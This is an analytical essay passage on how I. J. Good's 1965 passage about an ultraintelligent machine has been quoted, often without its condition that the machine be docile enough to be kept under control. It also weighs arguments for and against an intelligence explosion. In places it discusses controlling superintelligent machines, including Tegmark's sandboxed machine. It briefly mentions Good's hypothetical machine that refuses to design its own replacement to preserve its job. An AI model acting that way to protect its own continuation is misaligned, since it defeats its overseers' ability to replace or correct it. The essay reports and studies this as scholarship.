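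The paragraph after the passage was relevant too. Chalmers concludes that the main obstacles to a singularity will probably involve motivation rather than capacity. Intelligent systems might be able to create more intelligent ones but not want to. Good's story of the machine that declined to design its own replacement is an example, and he offers an answer to it.

In a footnote about Good's life, Yudkowsky gives Good's original name as Isadore Jacob Gudak and mentions the Good–Turing estimator, which can be used to calculate how likely it is that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen. Good also discusses this kind of problem in the technical body of the 1965 paper and considers it relevant to intelligence, which people sometimes define as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. The footnote establishes Good's standing as a statistician but doesn't connect the estimator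 with the paper.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that Yudkowsky recommends as a compact survey, cites Good's 1970 article "Some future social repercussions of computers" as well as his 1965 paper. In the 1970 article, Good returned to the subject, considered whether people could simply unplug a dangerous machine, and proposed an association to discuss the implications. Readers who knew only the shortened quotation would not expect him to have written this.

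Muehlhauser and Salamon also make Good's docility condition one of the three main claims of their chapter. They argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Good had put the benefit in his main clause and the need for control in a proviso, and his sentence did not say what would happen if the proviso failed. Their claim covers both cases, so repeating only the hopeful half leaves an obvious gap, whereas Good's proviso can be cut without leaving one.

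### What these writers could read

Good's 58-page paper appeared in a 1965 volume of a technical series and was not easy to find, so a writer in the 1990s might reasonably have relied on somebody else's extract. Writers had much less excuse after September 1999, when Robert Bradbury put a transcription of the whole paper on the web. According to his closing note, he created the page on 13 September and last changed it on 14 November. Muehlhauser's website later hosted a copy.

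The transcription of Good's paper has faults. Where Good discusses what the machine would be worth, his chance of success appears as "108", which cannot be a probability and is obviously a power of ten that lost its formatting. Beside it is an unresolved note to check the superscript. The reference list has a similar query about the spelling of a name. But the passage is complete, with its three references, its condition and its remarks on science fiction, so anyone who read it there would have seen the end of sentence 3.

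Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Kurzweil all cut the condition, but each cited a source that includes it. Yudkowsky links the title of Good's paper to a web copy in the same sentence that introduces his shortened quotation. This makes his cut easier to detect than Kurzweil's, although people seldom check a quotation when nothing suggests that it is incomplete. Every version of Vinge's essay includes the condition, and Chalmers lists that essay in his bibliography, while Kurzweil quotes it on the same page as Good.

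It doesn't follow that any of them noticed the condition and decided to remove it. A writer could read Vinge's essay, forget the details and years later copy Good's sentences from a source that had already left out the ending. Kurzweil, Chalmers and Yudkowsky print the same words with the same two omissions. They may have copied from one another or from a common source, but each could also have made the same cuts independently, since the references are an obvious thing to drop and the comma after "make" is an easy place to stop.

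Kurzweil gives the title of Vinge's essay as "The Technological Singularity", which suggests he used the revised text. That text has a single "any" where the symposium text has two, so the doubled word can't show whether he took Good's sentences from Vinge. If he did, he or an editor removed both the condition and the forecast that Vinge had joined to it. Without the forecast, the quotation did not set the end of the twentieth century as the deadline for an ultraintelligent machine. That deadline had passed by 2005, and Kurzweil's book gives confident dates of its own. The omission was convenient, but that is not evidence of intent, and epigraphs are normally short.

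Virginia Tech's reprint matters much less for access than Bradbury's transcription. Good's old department issued it on 5 March 2005 as Technical Report 05-3. The catalogue record describes it as three pages reprinted from *Advances in Computers*, which is too short to be the whole paper. If these are the first three pages of the printed version, they are pages 31 to 33 and include the passage.

The department may have retyped the text instead of photocopying it, though the evidence is slight. The record for Good's reprint lacks the line-break hyphen of the printed opening sentence but has one a few lines later, in "ultra-intelligent machines", as if somebody had copied the abstract from a page with different line breaks. The Introduction is only about 700 words long, so three retyped pages would probably also reach the passage. The university added the record to its online repository in May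 2019, after all the quotations in the table.

Since the whole paper was available, the narrow quoting after 1999 must have other causes. One good reason is that most of the paper is technical. Even in Section 2, Good spends several paragraphs on matters such as connecting artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. A philosopher or economist of AI in 2010 had little reason to quote those pages, while the passage gave a definition and an argument in three sentences. This explains why everyone chose the same paragraph, but not the loss of the condition, which is part of a sentence they all printed.

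Copying explains that better, and in one case the evidence is strong. After the shortened quotation, Awret has a seventeen-word sentence about Vinge's introduction of the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. Chalmers's paper has the identical sentence two pages after the same shortened quotation. Two people would hardly write the same seventeen words about Vinge independently, though they might stop quoting Good at the same comma. Awret was introducing a discussion of Chalmers's paper and almost certainly took both the quotation and the sentence from it. He could have done this without knowing that Good's sentence continued, and so could anyone who quoted Good from him.

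## The quotation in popular books and journalism

The documentary film-maker James Barrat took the title of *Our Final Invention* (2013), his popular book about the dangers of AI, from Good's sentence about the last invention. He cut that sentence at the same place as Kurzweil, Chalmers and Yudkowsky. Unlike them, he marked the cut, and about 200 words later he printed the missing condition and complained that other writers leave it out. Three of his reviewers repeated Good's claim without the condition.

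### How Barrat quoted Good

The website io9 published an extract from the book under the title *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In it Barrat travels to Blacksburg, where Good taught, to ask Good's friends how he came up with the intelligence explosion. Barrat introduces the passage as "a simple and elegant proof", which is more than Good claimed for it, and prints the first three sentences. The quotation stops at "need ever make", followed by three dots.

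Barrat then restates the argument, writing that after the explosion people wouldn't have to invent anything else, because machines would meet all their needs. The words "wouldn't have to" preserve the sense of Good's "need", but the claim that machines would meet all human needs goes beyond the passage, which is only about inventions. Up to this point, Barrat has presented Good as entirely cheerful, someone who thought of smarter machines as an "inescapable and beneficial milestone".

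In the next paragraph, Barrat says that two important ideas "almost always get left out" when people use the passage. One is the paper's opening sentence, about human survival. The other is the second half of sentence 3. He reprints sentence 3 in full, with his own emphasis.

So Barrat held the condition back deliberately. He doesn't explain why, but the order of the chapter makes his reason fairly clear. He first shows readers the quotation as they would have met it elsewhere, along with the argument it seems to make, and then tells them what is missing, so that they discover the condition. He treats Good's opinions the same way, first saying that he had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, and leaving until the end a 1998 autobiographical note that shows Good had become a pessimist.

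Barrat's one mistake about the paragraph is to call sentence 3 its last sentence. Two sentences on science fiction follow it, so his ellipsis omits more than he later restores. He must have had access to more of Section 2 than the passage, because he also quotes Good's reply to Bowden and a remark that ultraintelligent machines will be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". His readers miss little, because the second of these extracts ends with Good saying that his remarks deserve emphasis "outside of science fiction", which is close to the complaint in sentence 4.

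Barrat is generally careful to mark omissions. He marks both of his cuts to the reply to Bowden with dots, and he keeps Good's "fairly probable". He is looser in his summary afterwards, where he says that superintelligence would cost "a few dollars more", though Good estimated double the price. In the passage itself, his only unmarked cut is the familiar one, the three references at the end of sentence 2.

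The weakness of his method is that the condition is in a different paragraph from the main quotation. Anyone who copies only the three-sentence block gets the shortened claim and has to decide what to do with the ellipsis.

### From three dots to a full stop

The philosopher Stephen Cave reviewed Barrat's book for the Financial Times, together with other recent books on superintelligence, and the blog Afflictor reposted part of his review. Cave quotes 32 words of the passage, from "There would then unquestionably be", halfway through sentence 2, to "need ever make", where he puts a full stop and Barrat has dots. In the next two paragraphs, he doesn't mention the condition.

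Dots can easily become a full stop. At the end of a quotation in running prose they look as if the writer is trailing off, and many editors delete them when the quoted words already form a complete sentence, as Good's do at "make". The dots in Barrat's block quotation at least let readers see that Good had more to say, which Cave's readers had no reason to suspect.

Cave may well have copied the words from Barrat, since he was reviewing Barrat's book and calls "Good's prophecy" the heart of it in his next sentence. The comma after "intelligence explosion" is inside the quotation marks, in the American style, which is odd for a British newspaper and suggests that Cave took the words from an American text. But most copies of the passage have the comma there, so it is only weak evidence that he used Barrat's book.

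Versions that cut Good's sentence without marking the omission were also easy to find elsewhere. *BOOK DRAFT*, a LessWrong post containing part of a planned book on ethics and superintelligence, prints three of Good's sentences and ends the last at "make" with a full stop. It then borrows terminology from Chalmers, whose paper is the most likely source of that cut. Cave could have used a text like this, but he more likely used the book he was reviewing. If so, he dropped a condition that Barrat had taken care to restore.

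Cave or his editor probably changed the dots to a full stop. A third possibility is that the blog, Afflictor, did it, since its copy of the review is careless and repeats one paragraph. But careless pasting tends to repeat or lose whole stretches of text, and seldom makes a change like this.

The cut matters more in Cave's review than in most places because Cave cites Good against the tempting idea that AI would be a tool, like the wheel or the laptop, that people could use to further their interests. He says Good realised fifty years ago why it would not be. This is partly fair, since Good's machine could design better machines and a wheel cannot. Cave's version of the argument needs a machine only "slightly more intelligent than us", which is a far lower bar than Good's. But Good's full sentence describes a case in which people keep the machine under control and benefit from it. Vinge quoted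 the condition in 1993 to object that such a machine would never be humankind's tool. By leaving the condition out, Cave ends up crediting Good with something close to Vinge's objection to him.

### Titles and paraphrases

A Kirkus Reviews writer who reviewed Barrat's book left out the quotation and wrote instead that "many experts" assert that the first superintelligent machine "will be our last invention", because it will "leave man's brainpower in the dust". The last phrase is Barrat's own and comes from the paragraph between his shortened quotation and his complaint about the missing condition, so the reviewer had read to within a few lines of the full sentence and probably past it.

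Good's claim reaches readers of Kirkus changed in three ways. It isn't attributed to him, and readers would suppose that a whole body of experts holds it. The word "will" has replaced "need", which turns the claim into a prediction. Good's condition has also been dropped. In the next sentence the reviewer doubts that any such computer is likely to defer to anyone, so readers learn about the danger, but not that the original claim depended on avoiding it.

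The reviewer at the website Fourmilab (2013) stayed closer to Good, writing that a superintelligent machine will be "the final invention we need to make", since it will anticipate anything that people might invent. This wording keeps "need" and gives a reason much like Good's, but again omits the condition. The reviewer also credits Good with the term "intelligence explosion" but uses it less accurately, for a process that takes "an eyeblink" and produces an intelligence at least a million times greater than any human's. Good specified neither a speed nor a size in the passage.

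Titles and headlines shorten the quotation further. In 2017 the magazine *Nautilus* published the opening story of *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, as "The Last Invention of Man". Barrat's title and io9's headline are also built on Good's phrase.

| Wording | Where it appears | What happened to "need" |
|---|---|---|
| "the last invention that man need ever make" | Good's paper, sentence 3 | – |
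| *Our Final Invention* | Title of Barrat's book | Dropped |
| "may be the last thing we ever invent" | io9's headline for the extract | Replaced by "may be" |
| "the final invention we need to make" | Review on Fourmilab | Kept |
| "will be our last invention" | Review in Kirkus Reviews | Replaced by "will be" |
| *The Last Invention of Man* | Title in Nautilus | Dropped |

None of the five later versions includes the condition. Leaving it out of a title is fair, because there is no room for it and nobody reads a title as a quotation. But dropping "need" makes the phrase ambiguous. An invention can be the last because people have no use for another, or because nobody is left to make one. Barrat's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, gives the phrase the second meaning, and is closer to Vinge's prediction than to anything in Good's passage. A reader who knew the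 phrase only from book covers and then learned that it came from Good would probably think he had predicted human extinction.

Barrat later took the title of his 2025 book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, from the other famous phrase in the passage. Its subtitle, *When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, roughly restates Good's definition in sentence 1, but begins with "when" where Good began with "let".

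### Writers who kept the condition

In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes the first three sentences and keeps the condition. He replaces Good's three references after "left far behind" with an ellipsis. This cut is harmless, unlike the one Cave made without marking it.

Koch's ellipsis shows that he didn't simply copy the quotation from Bostrom's book, which he was reviewing. Bostrom dropped the references without marking the cut, and a writer is unlikely to add an ellipsis in the right place without having seen the missing words or another copy that marks the gap. Koch, or whoever he copied from, must therefore have used a text other than Bostrom's, possibly Good's paper or the 2013 reprint of Vinge's essay, which also has an ellipsis at that point.

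Koch could have quoted the sentences on science fiction in support of his own opening. His review begins with Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers link all the computers on 96 billion planets and ask the result whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God", it replies, and when one of the engineers leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Brown's machine is far from docile, and by opening with it Koch was taking science fiction seriously, as Good recommends in sentence 5.

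Later in the review, Koch describes Bostrom's concern with the "control problem", the question of how to engineer superintelligent machines that are safe and beneficial. By then, Koch's readers have seen that Good raised a version of this problem in 1965, a fact that people who met the passage in Chalmers or Yudkowsky would have had to learn elsewhere.

Tegmark's story also quotes the first three sentences, including the condition, and he builds some of the plot on the quotation. The Omega Team, a group at an AI company, has made a machine called Prometheus that is extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. They concentrated on this skill because they had "bought the intelligence explosion argument" from Good. The quotation explains why they expect a machine that is still worse than people at many things to become better at everything.

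The condition explains why the Omegas are so nervous. In the text Nautilus published, they don't know how the machine's goals will change as it improves. They keep it off the internet, run the programs it writes inside a sealed virtual computer they call Pandora's Box, and refuse to build robotic factories that it could control directly. Only because Tegmark did not end the quotation at "make" can readers notice that Good had imagined the machine explaining how to keep it under control, whereas the Omegas arrange its confinement before they switch it on.

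The magazine text has a comma in "any man, however clever" that the book lacks. The comma doesn't affect the meaning, but a later text that has it might come from the magazine. It is much weaker evidence of a source than Vinge's doubled "any", because many people would add a comma there without thinking.

Keeping the condition takes very little space. Leonardo Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, a review of Tegmark's book for *New Left Review*, quotes only sentence 3, without its "Thus". It inserts "argued Good" after "make", at the comma where many other writers ended the quotation, and then gives the condition. The quotation is 29 words long, three words shorter than Cave's. Impett leaves out Good's definition and the step to the explosion, but he has just described a machine that keeps upgrading its own equipment, so the claim still comes with a reason.

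### Was the condition usually missing?

Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, quotes more of the passage than any of these writers. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote the book about keeping control of machines more powerful than people. He prints the first four sentences, including the condition. Because he includes both the condition and Good's complaint in sentence 4, his readers can take the complaint to cover the problem of control.

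Russell also quotes the paper's opening sentence, about human survival. He gives it separately, in his own introduction, and says that Good "becomes more circumspect" as the paper proceeds, so readers can tell that the two quotations come from different places. His other changes are harmless. He drops the three references without marking the cut, omits sentence 5, and prints "outside science fiction" where Good has "outside of science fiction".

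After the quotation, Russell calls the paragraph "a staple of any discussion of superintelligent AI" and adds that "the caveats at the end are usually left out". The plural is puzzling, since Good attached only one condition, but Barrat had made the same complaint six years earlier.

Barrat's complaint was fair when he made it. By 2013, Clarke, Kurzweil, Chalmers and Yudkowsky had all cut the condition, and Vinge was the only well-known writer who had kept it. Russell's complaint is harder to support. Bostrom kept the condition in 2014, Koch in 2015, Toon in 2016 and Tegmark in 2017, though Cave cut it in roughly the same years. These are only a few prominent texts, and Russell may have been thinking of talks, blog posts and collections of quotations such as organism.earth, where the short version still appears. But in widely read books and magazines, writers were by then more likely to keep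 the condition than to cut it.

Barrat's complaint may have helped, but Bostrom's book is at least as good an explanation. It was widely discussed, and anyone who copied the passage from it got the condition too, even without knowing that other writers had left it out.

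## From better design to an intelligence explosion

Most writers who shorten the passage keep its first two sentences, so their readers get everything Good wrote there in support of an explosion. They miss the two paragraphs that follow, in which he answers two objections and estimates how much more an ultraintelligent machine would cost than an ordinary one. The argument is compressed even when nobody cuts it. Its steps are:

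1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny, but step 3 doesn't follow from them alone. For the process to start, "even better" has to mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine designs better than any person. Chalmers supplies the missing reasoning. A machine that designs better than people can produce something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can produce something more intelligent than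 itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

The argument still has two gaps. First, Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people would probably build it, and it could outdo each of them separately without outdoing them all together. This gap is small because the definition requires the machine to "far" surpass any person. Second, a better designer produces a better design only if one exists. A chess grandmaster plays noughts and crosses no better than a bright child, because both already play it perfectly.

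### What the last step leaves out

Step 4 depends on premises that Good doesn't state. There must still be better designs to find at every stage, and the gains from one machine to the next must not shrink too fast. Each machine also needs the means to build its successor, such as equipment and energy, and a motive to build it.

Good seems to have assumed that better designs would remain to be found. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to imitate the brain, but he asked of the later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Chalmers expects room for improvement because human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit of what is physically possible. He accepts that there is a limit, so growth could not go on for ever.

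The premise about shrinking gains is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and the second is 50% better. The ability of later machines depends on how the gains change from there.

| Gain in each generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 3.4 | 58 | No ceiling |
| A fixed step of 0.5 (50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and so on) | 2.5 | 6 | No ceiling |
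| Half the previous percentage (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on) | 2.1 | 2.4 | Never exceeds about 2.4 |

The fixed steps show that shrinking percentage gains don't by themselves impose a ceiling, although fixed steps would take 114 generations to reach the 58 that constant gains reach in ten. Halving gains do impose a low ceiling. Yet every machine in the halving row still designs a better one, without end, as described in step 3.

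The third row contradicts Barrat's description of the passage as "a simple and elegant proof". In a proof, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but in this row steps 1 to 3 are all true and no explosion occurs. Good's two sentences come close to proving that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but the explosion is a conjecture that needs evidence about the size of the gains. Good himself expressed the same certainty as Barrat when he wrote "unquestionably".

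Even if the gains halve, step 4 is still right that human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people by definition, before it designs anything. A ceiling of 2.4 times its ability would fall short of an explosion, but it would not help people catch up.

The table lists generations, so it doesn't show how long the growth takes. Ten generations could take a decade or three centuries, and only growth within a decade would look much like an explosion. Chalmers separates growth in intelligence from what he calls a speed explosion, in which each machine also works faster than the last. If each generation needs two years of work at the first machine's speed to design the next, which is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. But speed cannot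 replace gains in ability. If the gains halve each time, intelligence still levels off at about 2.4, even over infinitely many generations.

In his review, as reposted on Afflictor, Cave presents Barrat as "following Good" when Barrat describes a machine that becomes superintelligent within days. Good comes closest to giving a timescale one paragraph after the passage, where he uses the word "gradually".

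### A machine that refuses and a machine nobody needs

That word comes from Good's reply to the story of a machine that would not design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good denies that this is "an insuperable difficulty", since such a machine could keep its job and improve itself with new equipment. His reply works for a machine that objects only to being replaced, but not for one that has no interest in improvement, expects improvement to change what it wants, or has owners who forbid it.

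*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives an economic motive for an AI to build a better AI, one that doesn't depend on its attachment to itself. An AI that cares only about making paperclips would want to build a successor that made them more efficiently, even if the successor superseded it. By the same reasoning, it would have grounds to refuse if it couldn't be confident that the successor would share its goal.

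Chalmers allows for motive by concluding only that superintelligence will follow "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a lack of motivation or an unfavourable situation such as a nuclear war. Good's sentence has no such qualification when it moves from what a machine "could" design to what "would" happen. Only readers who continue to the next paragraph learn that he had considered a machine that could design better machines but wouldn't.

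Good's second reply, about people's motives, answers Bowden's objection that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a person because making people is easier. Good had heard a speaker at an engineering meeting say something similar, and he comments that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion.'" He concedes that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical.

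Good probably conceded too much. Bowden's comparison covers producing only one mind, but the owner of a machine of ordinary intelligence could copy it without spending twenty years educating each copy. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers in 1985. A thousand machines no cleverer than their makers could speed up the search for a better design, so Good could have answered Bowden without assuming that anybody would build an ultraintelligent machine directly.

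### Double the cost

Good thought it "fairly probable" that people who could build the ordinary machine could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". Writers who quote only the passage leave out this claim, which connects the passage to machines people might really build. Sentences 1 and 2 describe what follows from a machine that far surpasses everybody. Engineers would presumably first build a machine about as capable as a person, and nothing in those sentences implies that such a machine would design a better one. The double-cost claim makes the step from that machine to an ultraintelligent one look small.

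In Cave's review, Good "pointed out" that a machine "even slightly more intelligent than us" would take over the design of further machines. But such a machine would be only a slightly better designer, and the combined work of many engineers could outweigh its advantage. Good avoids this objection by specifying a machine "far" more intelligent than people, though he then has to explain how anyone would reach that level. His explanation was an estimate that he held with moderate confidence. Cave merges this stage with the explosion that follows it, so Good's "unquestionably" appears to apply as soon as machines overtake people.

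Good gives no reason for choosing double. In his favour, the brain of a genius needs about as much food and space as anybody else's, so large differences in intellectual achievement don't always require much more hardware. But an ultraintelligent machine has to surpass the genius by a wide margin too. Later in Section 2, Good reports an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and jokes, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, then extra components do little unless somebody also knows how to arrange them, which counts against his choice. As an illustration, he priced a simulation of every neuron in a person at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per neuron, so doubling that would have been expensive.

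*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of an AI model's ability, rise with training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model. The estimate is about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.69). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. By this rough comparison, a doubling covers little more than a quarter of the gap between the two models, and nobody would call that the gap between an ordinary machine and an ultraintelligent one.

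This suggests that doubling is a modest step and that Good's estimate needs an argument he did not give. It doesn't refute him, because compute is only part of the cost of a model, the index doesn't mark where ultraintelligence would begin, and he had a brain-like machine in mind.

Chalmers avoids relying on Good's double-cost estimate by dividing the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, will follow soon afterwards. The third is that AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, will follow soon after that. The step from AI to AI+ replaces Good's estimate and is much easier to defend. Chalmers allows decades for it, names no price, and assumes only that people can extend somewhat further whatever method produced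 AI. He then applies Good's reasoning to the step from AI+ to AI++. Because he starts from a lower level of intelligence than Good does, more of the increase has to come from later gains.

### Whether the gains shrink

The last step of Chalmers's argument relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a designer's intelligence always brings a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, the gains follow the pattern in the first row of the table. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky leaves the matter open and asks what return a machine gets on the thinking it puts into improving itself. The outcomes he compares, from fizzling out to an explosion, depend on the answer.

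The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument that a series of increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". In his reply to critics, Chalmers says that McDermott overlooked a definition. Chalmers had stipulated that each machine in the series exceeds the one before by at least some fixed amount, which rules out a limit. The definition repairs the logic, but it guarantees only the growth in the second row of the table, where ability reaches 6 after ten generations, not 58. A definition also cannot make a machine capable of building a successor that much better. Chalmers accepts that a critic could question whether machines would have this capability, but he says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to doubt it.

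In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, quotes Good's first two sentences as the source of the best-known version of the hypothesis. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. His several objections are only to the claims about growth after that point.

Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending vastly more on research. Clever machines would face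 the same problem, he argues, because the shortage of easy discoveries doesn't depend on who is doing the research.

He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess and Go ratings, so intelligence might not grow explosively even if hardware keeps improving rapidly.

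Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, who designed a computer while an average person designed "nothing of importance", although the difference between them was relatively small. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did. Both replies are convincing, and one early success can't establish what happens after many rounds of improvement.

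Bostrom's model of an explosion makes an even stronger assumption, that intelligence becomes easier to raise as it grows. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. To support the assumption, Bostrom supposes that computers have doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but the semiconductor figures show that the effort was not roughly constant.

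Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person, which is more specific than anything in Good's passage. A slower or smaller explosion could fit Good's words and avoid most of Thorstad's objections. The objections still count against Good's word "unquestionably", because Thorstad's examples raise questions about whether the explosion would follow.

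Thorstad softened his abstract before publication. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), and "undersupported" in the published version, which has the same title. The later word suits his argument better, because his examples put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion but don't show that one can't happen.

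Defenders of the explosion answer that harder problems need not slow progress if research effort grows fast enough. Suppose that every doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the previous one. If a machine with doubled ability does three times as much research in a year, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If it does only one and a half times as much, each doubling takes a third longer, and progress slows. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already allow for diminishing returns. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the difficulty of the research or the machines' capacity to do it grows faster. Better drugs did not do further drug research, so past experience with drugs and transistors can't settle that question.

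### The strength of the feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues express this race as a measurable condition. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which in turn finds better algorithms. Progress would keep accelerating, even with no growth in human labour or computing power, if the product of three numbers exceeded 1.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year on the available estimates, so the ratio is about 1.
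- The response of research to capability is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5 points, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute does.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

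Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's engineers said that using Claude made them four times as productive. They spread that fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which comes to about 9% a point. The product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the response to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. One sign of a rise is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

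If a loop is below the threshold and the three numbers hold steady, progress continues without limit but at a falling percentage rate, as in the second row of the table. The low ceiling in the third row would need a further obstacle, such as algorithms that work well only in very large models or a shortage of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider both obstacles possible.

They also quote part of Good's second sentence, beginning at "an ultraintelligent machine could design", as an example of the view that fully automating AI research is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They are right that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent his explosion. But they count research as automated once AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, whereas Good's machine does it far better than anyone. They also reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities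 that become infinite in finite time, which Good never claimed. His argument could therefore fail by their definition and still describe what most people would call an explosion.

Good's job-protecting machine improved itself "by acquiring new equipment". The 15% threshold leaves this out because the calculation holds compute fixed. In a fuller version of the model, more capable AI brings in money to buy more chips, so the rest of the loop can be weaker. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet quantified that version, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

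The growing use of AI in research is easier to document than a self-sustaining loop of improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technology as a whole. This process can involve people, AI agents and computing facilities together, and doesn't require one program to rewrite itself. On this reading, the fact that AI does a larger share of research is not yet evidence of an explosion, because improvements from one cycle must also add to the capacity for the next.

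Such a loop could also start with a machine that is not ultraintelligent by Good's definition. The machine would have to be good at improving AI, but people could still surpass it at other intellectual activities. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to software, mathematics and other easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one.

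## "Last invention" and the condition attached to it

From the intelligence explosion Good concludes, in sentence 3, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people "need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Readers can confuse the first half of that sentence with two other claims:

- People will no longer need to invent anything, because machines can do it for them. This is Good's claim.
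- People will no longer invent anything.
- People will no longer exist, so there will be nobody to invent anything.

Neither of the other claims follows from Good's. People could keep inventing after they no longer needed to, just as some people who own cars still walk to work. They could also stop inventing while they still needed to, for instance if they had lost the skill.

### What "need" means

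Clarke called "need" the operative word in his Playboy essay, and he understood at least that people may keep doing things they don't need to do. He predicted that once all the chess grandmasters were electronic, people would set up new categories and play among themselves. He also thought science could keep people happily occupied for centuries, whatever the machines knew.

Clarke slightly alters Good's word "need". Good uses it as a verb, so "need make" means "have to make". Clarke uses it as a noun when he writes that perhaps 99 per cent of all the men who ever lived "have known only need". He means hunger and toil, whereas Good refers only to relief from having to invent. Later in the essay Clarke asks what the optimum human population would be in a world run by machines, and remarks that one possible answer is zero. The essay therefore includes the possibility that no people will be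 left to invent anything, though Clarke doesn't attribute it to Good.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected medicine and other fields to make giant strides every month, and thought that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". An editor disagreed in a bracketed note at the end of the chapter, suggesting that people might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. If so, people would still need to make some discoveries themselves. Good's 1965 paper rules this out by definition, since a machine that people could beat at even one kind of research would not be ultraintelligent.

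The economist Carl Benedikt Frey made a similar objection in an article in the Taipei Times (2026). He argues that for the "last invention" claim to hold, machines would have to outperform people who are using machines. His example is the board game Go, where programs had seemed unbeatable since 2016. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably beat the best of them by steering play into unusual positions. A program with such a weakness doesn't far surpass every person even at Go, so Frey's example shows how easily people could mistake an impressive machine for an ultraintelligent one, but not that they would still need to invent things if they had a real one.

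Frey's point about practical knowledge is harder to answer. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn his methods from blueprints. Much of what makes a factory work is in its workers' routines. Good's definition covers intellectual activities but doesn't guarantee that the machine has access to this practical knowledge, so some inventing might remain for the people who have it. Frey also mentions clinical trials and regulatory approval, but these are weaker examples because Good's sentence doesn't imply that people could stop running trials.

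### From "need" to "will"

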